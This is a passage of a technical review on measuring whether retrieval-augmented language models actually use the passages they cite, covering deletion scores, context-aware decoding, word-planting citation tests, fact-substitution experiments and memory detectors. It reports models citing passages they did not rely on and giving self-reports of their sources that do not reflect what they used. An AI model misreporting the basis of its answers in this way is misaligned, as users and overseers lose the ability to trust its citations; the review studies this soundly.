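A more thorough remedy is the Shapley value, which *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies to retrieved documents. This method considers every possible order of adding the passages and averages how much each passage contributes when added. In the example, A adds 0.74 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, for an average of 0.375. B gets the same score, and the two add up to the full 0.75. An exact calculation can require a lot of computation because it needs the answer's probability for every subset of passages.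 Six passages have 64 subsets, and twenty have more than a million.

None of these remedies deals with the model's own memory, which acts like another copy of the passage that can't be removed. An answer the model already knows stays likely even without any documents, so every passage scores close to 0. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four well-known attribution methods and found them unreliable when the model's weights also contained the fact. Abbas and colleagues found that leave-one-out was only slightly better than chance at telling whether a claim came from the passages or from memory.

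Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept low scores in such cases because a model that already knows a fact may not rely on the context for it. But the model may still use the passage for a fact it already knows, as in the Berlin example. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used classifiers to predict whether an answer came from the context or from memory. When either source would have been enough, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. They were less accurate when the answer's exact words appeared in an unrelated passage, so the figure is uncertain. If it is roughly right, deletion misses many cases in which the model used a passage.

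A high score is therefore much better evidence that the model used a passage than a low score is that it didn't. If deleting a passage makes the answer far less likely, and the deletion hasn't garbled the remaining text, the answer depended on that passage. If the likelihood doesn't change, the model may have ignored the passage, or it may have used the passage but been able to get the same answer from another copy or from memory. Li and colleagues propose that when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, a system should report that the model used no passage. This warning is sensible, but it would be wrong whenever two passages agree closely enough to replace each other.

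### Steering the answer with the same contrast

The comparison that measures a passage's influence can also increase it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave the LLaMA model a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many times it had won. The model answered "Two", which had been true when its training data was collected. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice at every step, once with the context c and once without it, and favours tokens that the context makes more likely. With x as the question and y₍<t₎ as the answer so far, it chooses the next token yₜ from

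softmax[(1 + α) logit(yₜ | c, x, y₍<t₎) − α logit(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)]

Softmax turns the logits, or raw scores, into probabilities. α sets how strong the adjustment is. At 0 the model writes as usual, and higher values subtract more of the scores it would give from memory alone.

Suppose that with the document, "Two" has a logit of 5 and "Three" has 4.5, so the model would normally write "Two". Without the document, "Two" still has 5 but "Three" has 2. With α = 1, the adjusted score for "Two" is 2 × 5 − 5 = 5, and for "Three" it is 2 × 4.5 − 2 = 7. The document raised the logit of "Three" by 2.5, and the adjustment adds that increase a second time, which puts "Three" ahead of "Two".

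The method needs no training, but it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary decoding, according to *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024). Shi and colleagues found that it made news summaries more consistent with the articles for all eight models they tested. They also tested it on two sets of factual questions. In one, each question came with a genuine document containing the answer. In the other, NQ-Swap, the document had a random name or other entity in place of the answer, and a response counted as correct only if it repeated the replacement.

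| Model | Document | Matches the document, ordinary decoding | Matches the document, context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 30 billion parameters | Genuine | 23.8% | 34.0% |
| LLaMA, 30 billion parameters | Altered | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion parameters | Genuine | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion parameters | Altered | 73.0% | 77.1% |

These models are several generations old, and current ones may follow documents more closely without help. FLAN-T5 had been trained on the genuine questions, which is probably why the method slightly reduced its score on them.

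The results for altered documents are the method's main success, but they also show its main drawback. Shi and colleagues count them as improvements because they want the model to follow the document, even though the planted answers are false. If a search engine returned a page with such an error, context-aware decoding would make LLaMA repeat it almost four times as often. The method suits a company that wants answers based on its own current documents, but it is risky for a system that searches the open web.

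Later methods apply the adjustment more selectively. AdaCAD, described in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026), sets the strength at each step from the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of predictions, so it changes them little when the document and the model's memory agree. *Accept or Repair* (2026) keeps the model's first answer if the passage supports it and uses the contrast only to repair unsupported answers. This selectivity limits the damage when there is nothing to correct, but it doesn't help when the passage is false. The contrast can show that the passage and the model's memory disagree, but not which is right. In the World Cup example the document was right and the memory was out of date, while in NQ-Swap it is usually the other way round.

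## Testing citations by planting words in an uncited passage

Deleting a passage shows whether the answer depends on it. Another experiment leaves the evidence in place and tests the citation instead. The experimenter copies a few words of the model's answer into a passage the answer did not cite, asks the question again, and checks whether the model now cites that passage. The experimenter must control the passages but does not need access to the model's probabilities, so the test also works on commercial models.

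### How the test works

The version that Khan and Bhuyan used has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from one sentence of the answer and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers again from the altered passages, and the program checks whether the same sentence now cites the passage with the planted words.

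One test question was who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him that mentions the role. The program then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to another passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode. On the second run, the model gave the same answer and cited the cartoon summary. The article about Ledger was still available and still supported the answer.

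If a model cites the passage it took a fact from, there is no obvious reason for it to switch its citation to another passage when words are planted there. Wallat and colleagues devised the test from their condition that irrelevant text should not change a faithful citation while the answer stays the same.

The model may word its second answer differently, so Khan and Bhuyan's program looks for the sentence that shares the most words with the original. The program plants the four consecutive words with the most characters.

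### The original experiment

In the published version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, along with five passages per question. Command R+ marks the exact words that each citation applies to, usually about four tokens, so the researchers planted those words in three kinds of passage.

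| Passage that received the words | Cases | Original statement reappeared | Altered passage cited for it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, retrieved for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant according to the model, but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

In one of the random cases, the question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2. The researchers then inserted his name in the middle of an unfinished sentence in a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that passage as well as the original two.

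The percentages leave out the roughly one third of cases in which the original statement did not reappear, because those cases had no matching citation to compare. Leaving them out is reasonable but raises the figures, which would be 9%, 39% and 35% as shares of all cases.

Wallat and colleagues summarise the result as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, which overstates what the experiment showed. The 57% is the share of altered passages that attracted a citation, and it doesn't measure how many of the original citations were unfaithful. In the *Rocky* example, the model may well have taken the name from passages 1 and 2, which it continued to cite. The planted words showed that it would also cite a passage that merely contained the name.

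### Subtracting the rate without planting

A raw rate can also include citations that the model would have given anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compare each result with a control in which the passages are the same but nobody has planted any words:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

The control rate is zero by construction when the four words go into a retrieved passage that the sentence did not cite, so the raw rate needs no correction. Without those words, the prompt is identical to the original. Khan and Bhuyan use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so the identical prompt produces the same answer. They chose the passage because that answer did not cite it for that sentence.

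If a system picks its words partly at random, the control would not be zero. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, had GPT-5.4 write answers again from the same search results, and whether it cited a particular source changed in 15% of cases. In a planting test on such a system, some of the apparent effect would be noise, so the experimenter would have to measure the control by rerunning the unaltered prompt.

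The control rate can also be 100%. This happens when the words are planted in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence, and the program counts a citation to that passage anywhere in the new answer. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cited 58 of 69 such passages after planting, a raw rate of 84%. It had cited all 69 before planting, so the attributable rate is −16 percentage points. Across the four datasets that Khan and Bhuyan used, the raw rates were 79% to 90% and the attributable rates were −21 to −10 points.

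Counting only citations on the matching sentence solves this problem. The control rate then falls to almost zero, and the attributable rate on the same passages is between 10.6% and 19.7%, although three of the four datasets have few cases. The control therefore undermines raw rates that count any citation to an already cited passage, but not the 55% that Wallat and colleagues report for passages cited for a different statement, because they counted only citations attached to the planted statement.

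In the random-passage test, Khan and Bhuyan replaced one of the retrieved passages with a random one as well as planting words, so they had to measure how often the models cited the random passage without planted words. This happened in only 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%), so the correction was negligible.

### How often the citation moves

Khan and Bhuyan took about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions, QAMPARI (questions with many answers) and HAGRID use Wikipedia passages, while RAGTruth uses web text. Their main measure is the rate for retrieved but uncited passages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was

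- 14.0% on Natural Questions,
- 9.1% on QAMPARI,
- 14.8% on HAGRID, and
- 2.9% on RAGTruth.

They put this at about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia datasets. Pooling the three gives 145 of 1,123 sentences, closer to one in eight. They do not know why the rate is so much lower on RAGTruth, where the passages come from a different kind of source and the answers are longer. A rate measured on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to a model's behavior on another.

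The 14.0% on Natural Questions is also far below the 57% for Command R+ on the same dataset and a similar kind of passage. The two tests used different models and different citation rules. Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement, and cited about three on average, so it could add the altered passage to the others. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to end each sentence with exactly one citation, so it could cite the altered passage only instead of the original one. Khan and Bhuyan also kept the cases in which the planted words did not reappear in the new answer, which Wallat and colleagues would have left out.

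### Search agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan mainly wanted to know whether training a model to search and answer correctly also improves its citations. They tested three agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, so differences between an agent and the original model should come from the training.

Search-R1, from Jin and colleagues, learned from an outcome-only reward. *ReSearch* (2025) also used an outcome-only reward, which combined the word overlap between the answer and a reference answer with a check on format. *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added a reward for evidence. Its agent writes out the relevant text it found before answering, and a separate model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, tries to answer the question from that text. The agent gets a higher reward when the other model answers correctly. None of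 the three rewards checks whether a citation points to the passage the agent used.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent detectably improved on the original model. Search-R1 and ReSearch were sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse, but none of their differences was statistically significant. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, but only the 3.0-point increase on RAGTruth was significant (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). That increase was no longer significant when Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in random passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer, so it is weak evidence that R-Search's training did harm.

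The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. That is about half the starting rate of 14%, and on RAGTruth the rate started at 2.9%, so it could not have fallen that far. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the confidence interval runs from a 6.9-point improvement to a 4.2-point deterioration, so the training could have halved the rate without the study confirming it. Khan and Bhuyan can rule out that the training eliminated the problem, but their results are too imprecise to support their conclusion that answer-only rewards leave faithfulness "exactly where they found it".

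The agents were also working under unfamiliar conditions. Their developers had trained them to search over several rounds, but Khan and Bhuyan switched off searching and gave every model the same five passages. Using the same passages made the comparison fair, though the result may not hold for agents doing their own searches.

The unfamiliar format seems to have affected Search-R1 in particular. It replied "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions items and 52% of the QAMPARI items, compared with 30% and 37% for the original model. It may have given up when it would normally have searched again. The test includes only questions that a model answered in the required format, so the rates for different models come from partly different questions. If Search-R1 tended to skip the questions that were hardest to cite correctly, its rates would look better than they should.

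The study also does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Unlike the original model, the agents received further training, trained on search data, and learned from rewards. Khan and Bhuyan did not compare them with a version fine-tuned on the same data without reinforcement learning. R-Search's worse result on RAGTruth could therefore come from its training data, and in the other two agents, a benefit from one part of the training could have cancelled out harm from another.

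### Whether the model is obeying the prompt

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model may move its citation to the altered passage simply because it is following the instruction to answer only from the passages. After planting, that passage does contain some of the answer's words.

This explanation works better for Command R+ than for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Command R+ could keep its original citations and add a passage that mentions Carl Weathers, which is careless but arguably within the instructions. The Qwen model replaced an article that states the whole fact with a passage containing an unfinished phrase, and following the prompt does not explain that switch to a worse source.

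The planted words may also mean more in some passages than in others. Adding "Carl Weathers" to a passage about the *Rocky* films that mentions Apollo Creed could bring it close to answering the question, whereas adding the name to a passage about Nixon could not. This may be why Command R+ cited altered passages more than four times as often when they were relevant as when they were random. If the model had only been matching words, the two rates should have been similar.

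Wallat and colleagues tried to check whether the altered passages contained the claim by taking the cases in which Command R+ had cited one and asking the question again with that passage alone. The model reproduced the original statement in 14% to 21% of these cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it received passages it had originally cited. They conclude, probably correctly, that most of the altered passages did not contain the claim, but the check is weak. Even with the originally cited passages, the model failed to reproduce the statement more than half the time, so such a failure doesn't show that a passage lacks the claim. Reproducing the statement doesn't show that the passage contains the claim either, because the model may have remembered the answer.

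Random passages provide better evidence because their subject is unrelated to the question and so can't contribute to the effect. When Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with them, the attributable rates were 10.8% on Natural Questions, 4.4% on QAMPARI, 7.6% on HAGRID and 2.1% on RAGTruth. About half to three quarters of the effect therefore remained with random passages, which makes it hard to argue that the model had found real evidence for its answer in these cases.

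The model could still be following the prompt literally, by looking for a passage that contains the words in its answer. But writing an answer and then looking for matching words to cite is much like what Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization, whatever the prompt said. Van Dort and Heuss found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct relies heavily on matching names when it decides whether to cite. This makes such a process more plausible, although they studied a different model and looked at matches between the document and the question, not the answer.

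Neither study excludes the further possibility that, on the second run, the model used the words "Heath Ledger plays the" from the cartoon summary in writing the answer. The new citation would then point to text that influenced the model but does not properly support the claim. Khan and Bhuyan suggest checking a sample of moved citations by hand, which would show how often the altered passage supports the answer but not whether the model used it. Deleting the altered passage would not show this either, because the article about Ledger also gives the answer.

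A moved citation is therefore good evidence that wording can determine which passage the model cites, but weaker evidence about where the answer came from. A citation that stays in place is also weak evidence about the answer's source. A model that remembered Ledger's role and then looked for a passage to cite would often choose the article about him both times, because it matches the answer better than four planted words do. The low rate on RAGTruth thus doesn't show that the citations there are faithful. Testing whether an answer came from the passages or from memory requires making the two disagree, as Abbas and colleagues did by changing the facts in the passages.

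## Testing use by changing a fact in the retrieved passages

Counterfactual substitution tests whether an answer comes from the retrieved passages or from the model's memory. The experimenter replaces a fact throughout the passages with a false alternative and asks the question again. If the new answer contains the false alternative, the model almost certainly took it from the passages. If it contains the original fact, which no longer appears in the passages, the model must have supplied it from memory.

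### Origin in entity substitution

The method comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, in which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) studied when models ignore the passages they are given. One test question was whom the United States fought in World War I, and the passage stated that the country had declared war on Germany in 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage, and the model still answered "Germany".

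Their program replaced every mention of the answer in a passage, usually with another answer of the same type, such as a person for a person or a date for a date. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated

memorization ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of new answers that give the original value and p_s is the share that give the substitute. Answers with neither value drop out of the ratio.

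The ratio rose with model size. On questions that appeared in the training data, or whose answers did, it was below 15% for a model with 60 million parameters and at least 50% for one with 11 billion. The type of substitute also affected the result. When the program replaced a number or date with a piece of text, which made the passage absurd, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on these familiar questions. Longpre and colleagues also trained a model on altered passages, which reduced the ratio on its training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

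*Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) describes entity substitution as the most popular way to test models on conflicting knowledge. Abbas and colleagues adapted it to answers with citations, in five steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. A program finds a number, typically a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
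3. The program replaces that number everywhere in the passages, including their titles, with a false one. By default it moves a year by 18 to 40 years.
4. The model answers the same question from the edited passages.
5. The program labels the claim "contextual" if the new answer gives the false value and "parametric" if it gives the original one. It discards most answers that give neither value or both.

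One test question asked who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The edited passages gave the film's year as 1952, but Qwen2.5-7B wrote "1977", the real year, and cited three of the edited passages. When asked when Apple made the first iPhone, the same model gave the date in the edited passages, 29 June 1967. That answer is false, but it shows that the model used the passages.

### How often models answered from memory

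Abbas and colleagues asked each of six open models 800 ambiguous factual questions. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the researchers could label came from the models' memory.

| Model | Labelled claims | From memory | 95% confidence interval | Claims from memory with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 12 of 27 |
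| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 66 of 70 |

Within the Qwen family, larger models answered from memory more often, presumably because they remember more facts. The evidence comes mainly from comparing the smallest and largest models, since the intervals for the three largest overlap. Model family matters at least as much as size. Llama-3.1-8B answered from memory nearly twice as often as Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size.

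The four larger models cited passages for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory. The edits made all of these citations wrong, but many would have looked correct if the passages had not been edited.

The rates also depend heavily on how far the program moves the number. They fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B when the shift was only 2 to 5 years, and rose to 16.3% and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years. A larger error gives the model more reason to reject the passage.

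*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found the same pattern in older commercial models, using more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of a drug was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. When given a document that said 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but when the document said 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. Models were also less likely to follow the document when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer.

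Qwen2.5-7B also answered from memory more often when the prompt included worked examples: in 12.6% of cases with four examples, compared with 5.4% with none. Abbas and colleagues suggest that examples teach the model to cite, so it makes more citable claims that can be wrong. That would explain a larger number of such claims but not a larger share. Increasing the number of retrieved passages from one to ten made no detectable difference.

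### Titles that gave away the original value

The first version of this experiment produced much higher rates because the program mistakenly edited the text of each passage but not its title. The text of a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might now give the year as 2029, but the model could still read "2016" in the title. If the model answered "2016", the program labelled the answer as coming from memory, although the model could have taken it from the title.

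Abbas and colleagues found this when people judged a sample of answers without seeing the automatic labels. These judges disagreed with the program on 18 of 97 cases, and 15 of the disagreements had the same cause. Depending on the test, the original value was still visible in a title or in the question for 31% to 95% of the claims that the program had attributed to memory.

| Model | Questions | Corrected rate | Rate with titles unedited |
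|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA | 15.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 8.2% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ELI5 | 4.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QAMPARI | 2.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 6.5% | 12.4% |

ASQA is the main question set, ELI5 asks for long explanations, and QAMPARI asks for lists. Abbas and colleagues put the overstatement at roughly twofold, which fits the two Qwen results on ASQA. It was only 1.4-fold for Llama and nearly sevenfold on QAMPARI, although the corrected QAMPARI rate is based on just three claims. The uncorrected rates were similar across question sets, which the researchers had at first taken as a sign that the finding was stable.

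A leftover value gives the model something to copy, and it may also encourage the model to answer from memory. *BlindToChange* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which models were more likely to ignore a correction if their own wrong answer also appeared in the context. A title that still contains the original year might have a similar effect. Other studies that replace facts in passages could have the same problem unless they edit every occurrence of the fact.

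### A model that noticed the edit

Qwen2.5-14B often gave the planted answer but warned that it might be wrong, a response the experiment had not allowed for. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, with citations, then added that the dates seemed unusually high and that "this could be an error in the provided information".

Abbas and colleagues counted an answer as flagging a conflict if it contained both the original and the planted value and objected to the source, which they detected with a list of phrases. Qwen2.5-14B flagged a conflict in 140 cases, or 25.7% of its records. Llama-3.1-8B did so five times, Qwen2.5-7B once, and the smaller models never. The researchers wrote the list after reading Qwen2.5-14B's answers, so they may have missed objections that other models worded differently. However, 58% of Qwen2.5-14B's undecided answers contained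 both values, compared with 16% for Qwen2.5-7B, and this comparison doesn't depend on the list.

About four fifths of the cases the model flagged involved an ordinary year rather than an impossible one, and in 43 flagged cases the edit moved the year by only 2 to 5 years. This fits the finding in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) that larger models are better at telling true input from false.

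These answers are hard to label, since the model drew on both the passages and its memory. Abbas and colleagues count them as contextual because the answers report the planted value. Excluding them would have raised the rate for Qwen2.5-14B from 13.3% to 20.0%, which is higher than Llama's.

When an answer repeated the planted value while objecting to it, human annotators tended to attribute the answer to memory, whereas the program attributed it to the passages. Three annotators judged 120 of the 14B model's answers. Where they reached a majority verdict, it matched the automatic label 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the annotators labeled the answer as coming from memory and the program labeled it as coming from the passages. Fifteen of those 18 answers were of this kind.

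### What the rates leave out

The method works only for answers that share a number with the passages. About 70% of the ASQA answers did, but 17% of the ELI5 answers and 22% of the QAMPARI answers. Qwen2.5-7B made only four claims from memory on ELI5 and three on QAMPARI, too few to conclude much about long explanations or lists. Results for claims about causes, names or opinions might also differ from those for dates.

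Between 19% and 24% of records had no label because the new answer contained neither value. If the models relied on memory at a different rate in these records than in the labeled ones, the published rates are biased, and there is no way to check this from the experiment.

The largest model Abbas and colleagues tested has 14 billion parameters. They think larger models might answer from memory more often, but they did not test this. Results in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) suggest that the trend may not continue so simply. Jeripity Venkata put a single false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", before a question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models gave their own answer before receiving the false sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% for Claude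 and 84.0% for GPT-5.5.

These figures are not directly comparable with the Qwen results because a passage, unlike a lone sentence, usually contains other clues to the truth. An article on the iPhone with its release date changed to 1967 would still describe a modern phone. Jeripity Venkata argues that such clues explain why some earlier studies found that models kept to what they had learned in training, while others found that they followed the supplied text. If so, part of the rate in *Cited but Unused* reflects how well a model detects inconsistent text.

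A model can also be right to ignore an edit. In another example from the study, the edited passages dated the beginning of the Seljuk Empire, a medieval state, to 1866. The model correctly answered 1037, but the program counted this as a failure to use the passages. Wu and colleagues score the same behaviour as a success. In their tests, when the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both followed the document about 90% of the time. Such a model is weighing the document against what it learned in training, which most users would want.

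Abbas and colleagues accept this point and describe their measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. They think the smallest edits come closest to testing where answers come from, because a date that is only a few years off is still plausible. On that basis, the more meaningful rates are 4.6% and 8.5%.

Even those rates describe only the answers given after the edit. As in the Berlin example, a model may have used the original passage and answered from memory only after the passage was edited.

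### Ten detectors compared

Editing passages and generating a second answer is too slow for routine use, so Abbas and colleagues tested whether faster measurements could identify the claims that came from memory. They evaluated each measurement by its AUROC, the chance that the measurement scores a randomly chosen claim from memory higher than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

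| Measurement | Mean AUROC | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between predictions with and without passages, at the disputed token | 0.79 | 0.67–0.90 |
| Change in entropy when the passages are removed, at the disputed token | 0.79 | 0.70–0.88 |
| ConSens, a comparison of the whole text's likelihood with and without passages | 0.70 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Sufficiency, as in SelfCite | 0.67 | 0.60–0.81 |
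| Change in the sentence's likelihood when the passages are removed | 0.67 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Removing one passage at a time, effects added up | 0.62 | 0.55–0.68 |
| Removing one passage at a time, largest effect | 0.61 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Necessity, as in SelfCite | 0.59 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Entailment by the best-matching passage | 0.51 | 0.45–0.55 |
| TrustMargin, a method based on likelihood margins | 0.46 | 0.38–0.53 |

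The two best measurements compare the model's predictions with and without the passages at the token that carries the disputed value. Entropy, for example, measures how widely the model spreads its predictions. If ten different years are equally likely without the passages, the entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a passage that makes one year nearly certain brings it close to 0. If the model is already nearly certain of the year without the passages, they can lower the entropy only slightly. A small change therefore suggests that the model answered from memory.

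Averaging over a whole sentence weakens the signal, because only one of about a dozen tokens carries the disputed value. Removing single passages works even less well, because another passage or the model's memory can often supply the same fact. ContextCite, which removes many random combinations of sentences, scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, no better than guessing.

Abbas and colleagues ran only one published system, ContextCite, directly. For the others, they rebuilt the quantity that each method calculates, so the original programs might score somewhat differently. None of these methods was designed for this task. A method can accurately measure how much a passage contributes to an answer and still fail to show whether the model would have answered from memory.

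The token-level scores are also higher than the detector would achieve in real use, because the researchers told it which number to examine. When it had to check every number in the answer and pick the most suspicious one, AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668. It ranked the disputed number first in 51% of answers, compared with 26% expected by chance.

### Why the entailment check failed

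Abbas and colleagues attribute the entailment result to how models choose citations. A model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the passage supports the claim and the check passes. They conclude that the failure is structural and doesn't come from a weak verifier.

This argument holds for ordinary retrieval, where the passages often agree with the model's memory, but not for the edited passages in this experiment. On Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value for 96.5% of the cited claims drawn from the passages, but for none of the 35 claims drawn from memory. When the model wrote "1977" and cited passages edited to give 1952, the verifier could have detected the contradiction by reading those passages.

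The entailment model scored an AUROC of 0.532 when checking the cited passages. A plain text search that flagged a claim whenever its number was missing from the same passages would have scored about 0.98. It would flag all 35 claims from memory and only 3.5% of the others, so its AUROC would be 0.965 + 0.035/2 if ties count as half.

The entailment scores also look wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, claims from memory averaged 0.329 and claims from the passages averaged 0.214. The verifier therefore rated most claims as poorly supported, including those whose number appeared in the cited passage, and gave slightly higher scores to the claims that the passages contradicted.

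Trying other verifiers did not help. Abbas and colleagues tested four entailment models on all six language models, and the 24 scores averaged 0.532. They take this as support for the structural explanation. But all four entailment models are similar small classifiers, so they may all handle numbers poorly.

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) paired each claim with two nearly identical pieces of evidence, only one of which supported the claim. A fact-verification model trained on a standard dataset changed its verdict on only 56% of these pairs. After training on such pairs, it changed its verdict on 86%.

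Larger language models are better at this. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) replaced the numbers in true claims with random ones of the same length and asked models to check the claims against the original evidence. With no examples in the prompt, the models rejected between 79% and 97% of the altered claims. The current judge models that Leung and colleagues tested also caught most altered facts, but they rejected many good citations. Such a judge would probably have scored well above 0.5 on the edited passages.

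The low score for entailment is therefore at least partly due to the verifier's errors. A better verifier would catch answers the model gave from memory that contradict the passages, which is useful when a document corrects something the model learned in training. It still could not detect that an answer came from memory if the passages happened to support it.

### What the model knew and what it used

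The token-level signal has a different weakness. Abbas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions without any passages to find out which values it had already learned.

| Could the model give the value without passages? | Claims | From memory after the edit | AUROC of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 220 | 29 (13.2%) | 0.651 |
| No | 205 | 6 (2.9%) | 0.812 |

Most of the claims the model made from memory concerned values it already knew, so a detector that tests what the model knows will find many of them. But the model followed the edited passages for 191 of the 220 values it knew, so assuming that it uses its memory whenever it can would have been wrong for 87% of those values.

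The signal is weaker within the group of known values, where it matters most to distinguish answers recalled from memory from answers taken from the passages. It largely separates facts the model has learned from facts it hasn't. Measurements taken only with the passages present were no better than chance on five of the six models. When a passage states the fact, the model's confidence in the answer is high whether or not the model has also learned that fact.

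Detectors that read the model's internal calculations might do better, but Abbas and colleagues did not test any. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* describes one for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers train a simple classifier to use the model's internal state to distinguish two kinds of prompt. In the first, the model can recall a name that the researchers have removed from the passage, so it has to answer from memory. In the second, the passage contains a name that the model could not recall in tests, so it has to get the name from the passage.

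The best classifiers scored up to 0.96 on F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, a version that uses the state at the start of the answer scored 0.77 to 0.81. Part of the signal may come from wording, because classifiers given only the text of the prompts scored about 0.65. A larger problem is that the training data leaves out prompts in which both sources contain the answer. Nobody has independent labels for those prompts, so the classifier's results on them are hard to check.

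Another approach is to ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what such a report depends on in *Context or Knowledge*, using four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A language model stores intermediate results for each token it processes, so researchers can alter its record of a document after it has answered. When the team replaced this record and then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge, the report never changed.

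They then replaced the stored record of the question and answer with one from a run that had used a different document. The question and answer were worded identically in both runs, but every report now matched the run that the record came from. The model's report therefore depends on information left over from answering the question, not on rereading the document.

The experiments by Afendulev and colleagues still may not show what the model used. Their runs differed in whether the document contained the answer, and they kept only those in which the model gave the expected report. If a model reads "The capital of France is Paris", answers "Paris" and reports that it used the document, the report may be true, or it may only reflect that the document contained the answer. The researchers say that their experiments do not distinguish having evidence available from using it.

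However, adjusting the same internal information while the model was answering did make it switch sources. When the document contradicted the model's memory, the adjustment switched 51% to 71% of answers from the document to memory, and 73% to 85% from memory to the document, even though the prompt told the model to do the opposite. The information therefore has some connection to the choice of source, but a detector would need to isolate the part that affects that choice.

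### When a warning is worth showing

A detector that is better than chance may still give too many false warnings. Abbas and colleagues worked out how accurate the warnings must be. Let p be the detector's precision, meaning the share of flagged claims that really came from memory. Let c be the cost of missing such a claim, measured in false alarms. A correct flag saves c and a false one costs 1, so the average gain per flag is

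p × c − (1 − p) = p(1 + c) − 1

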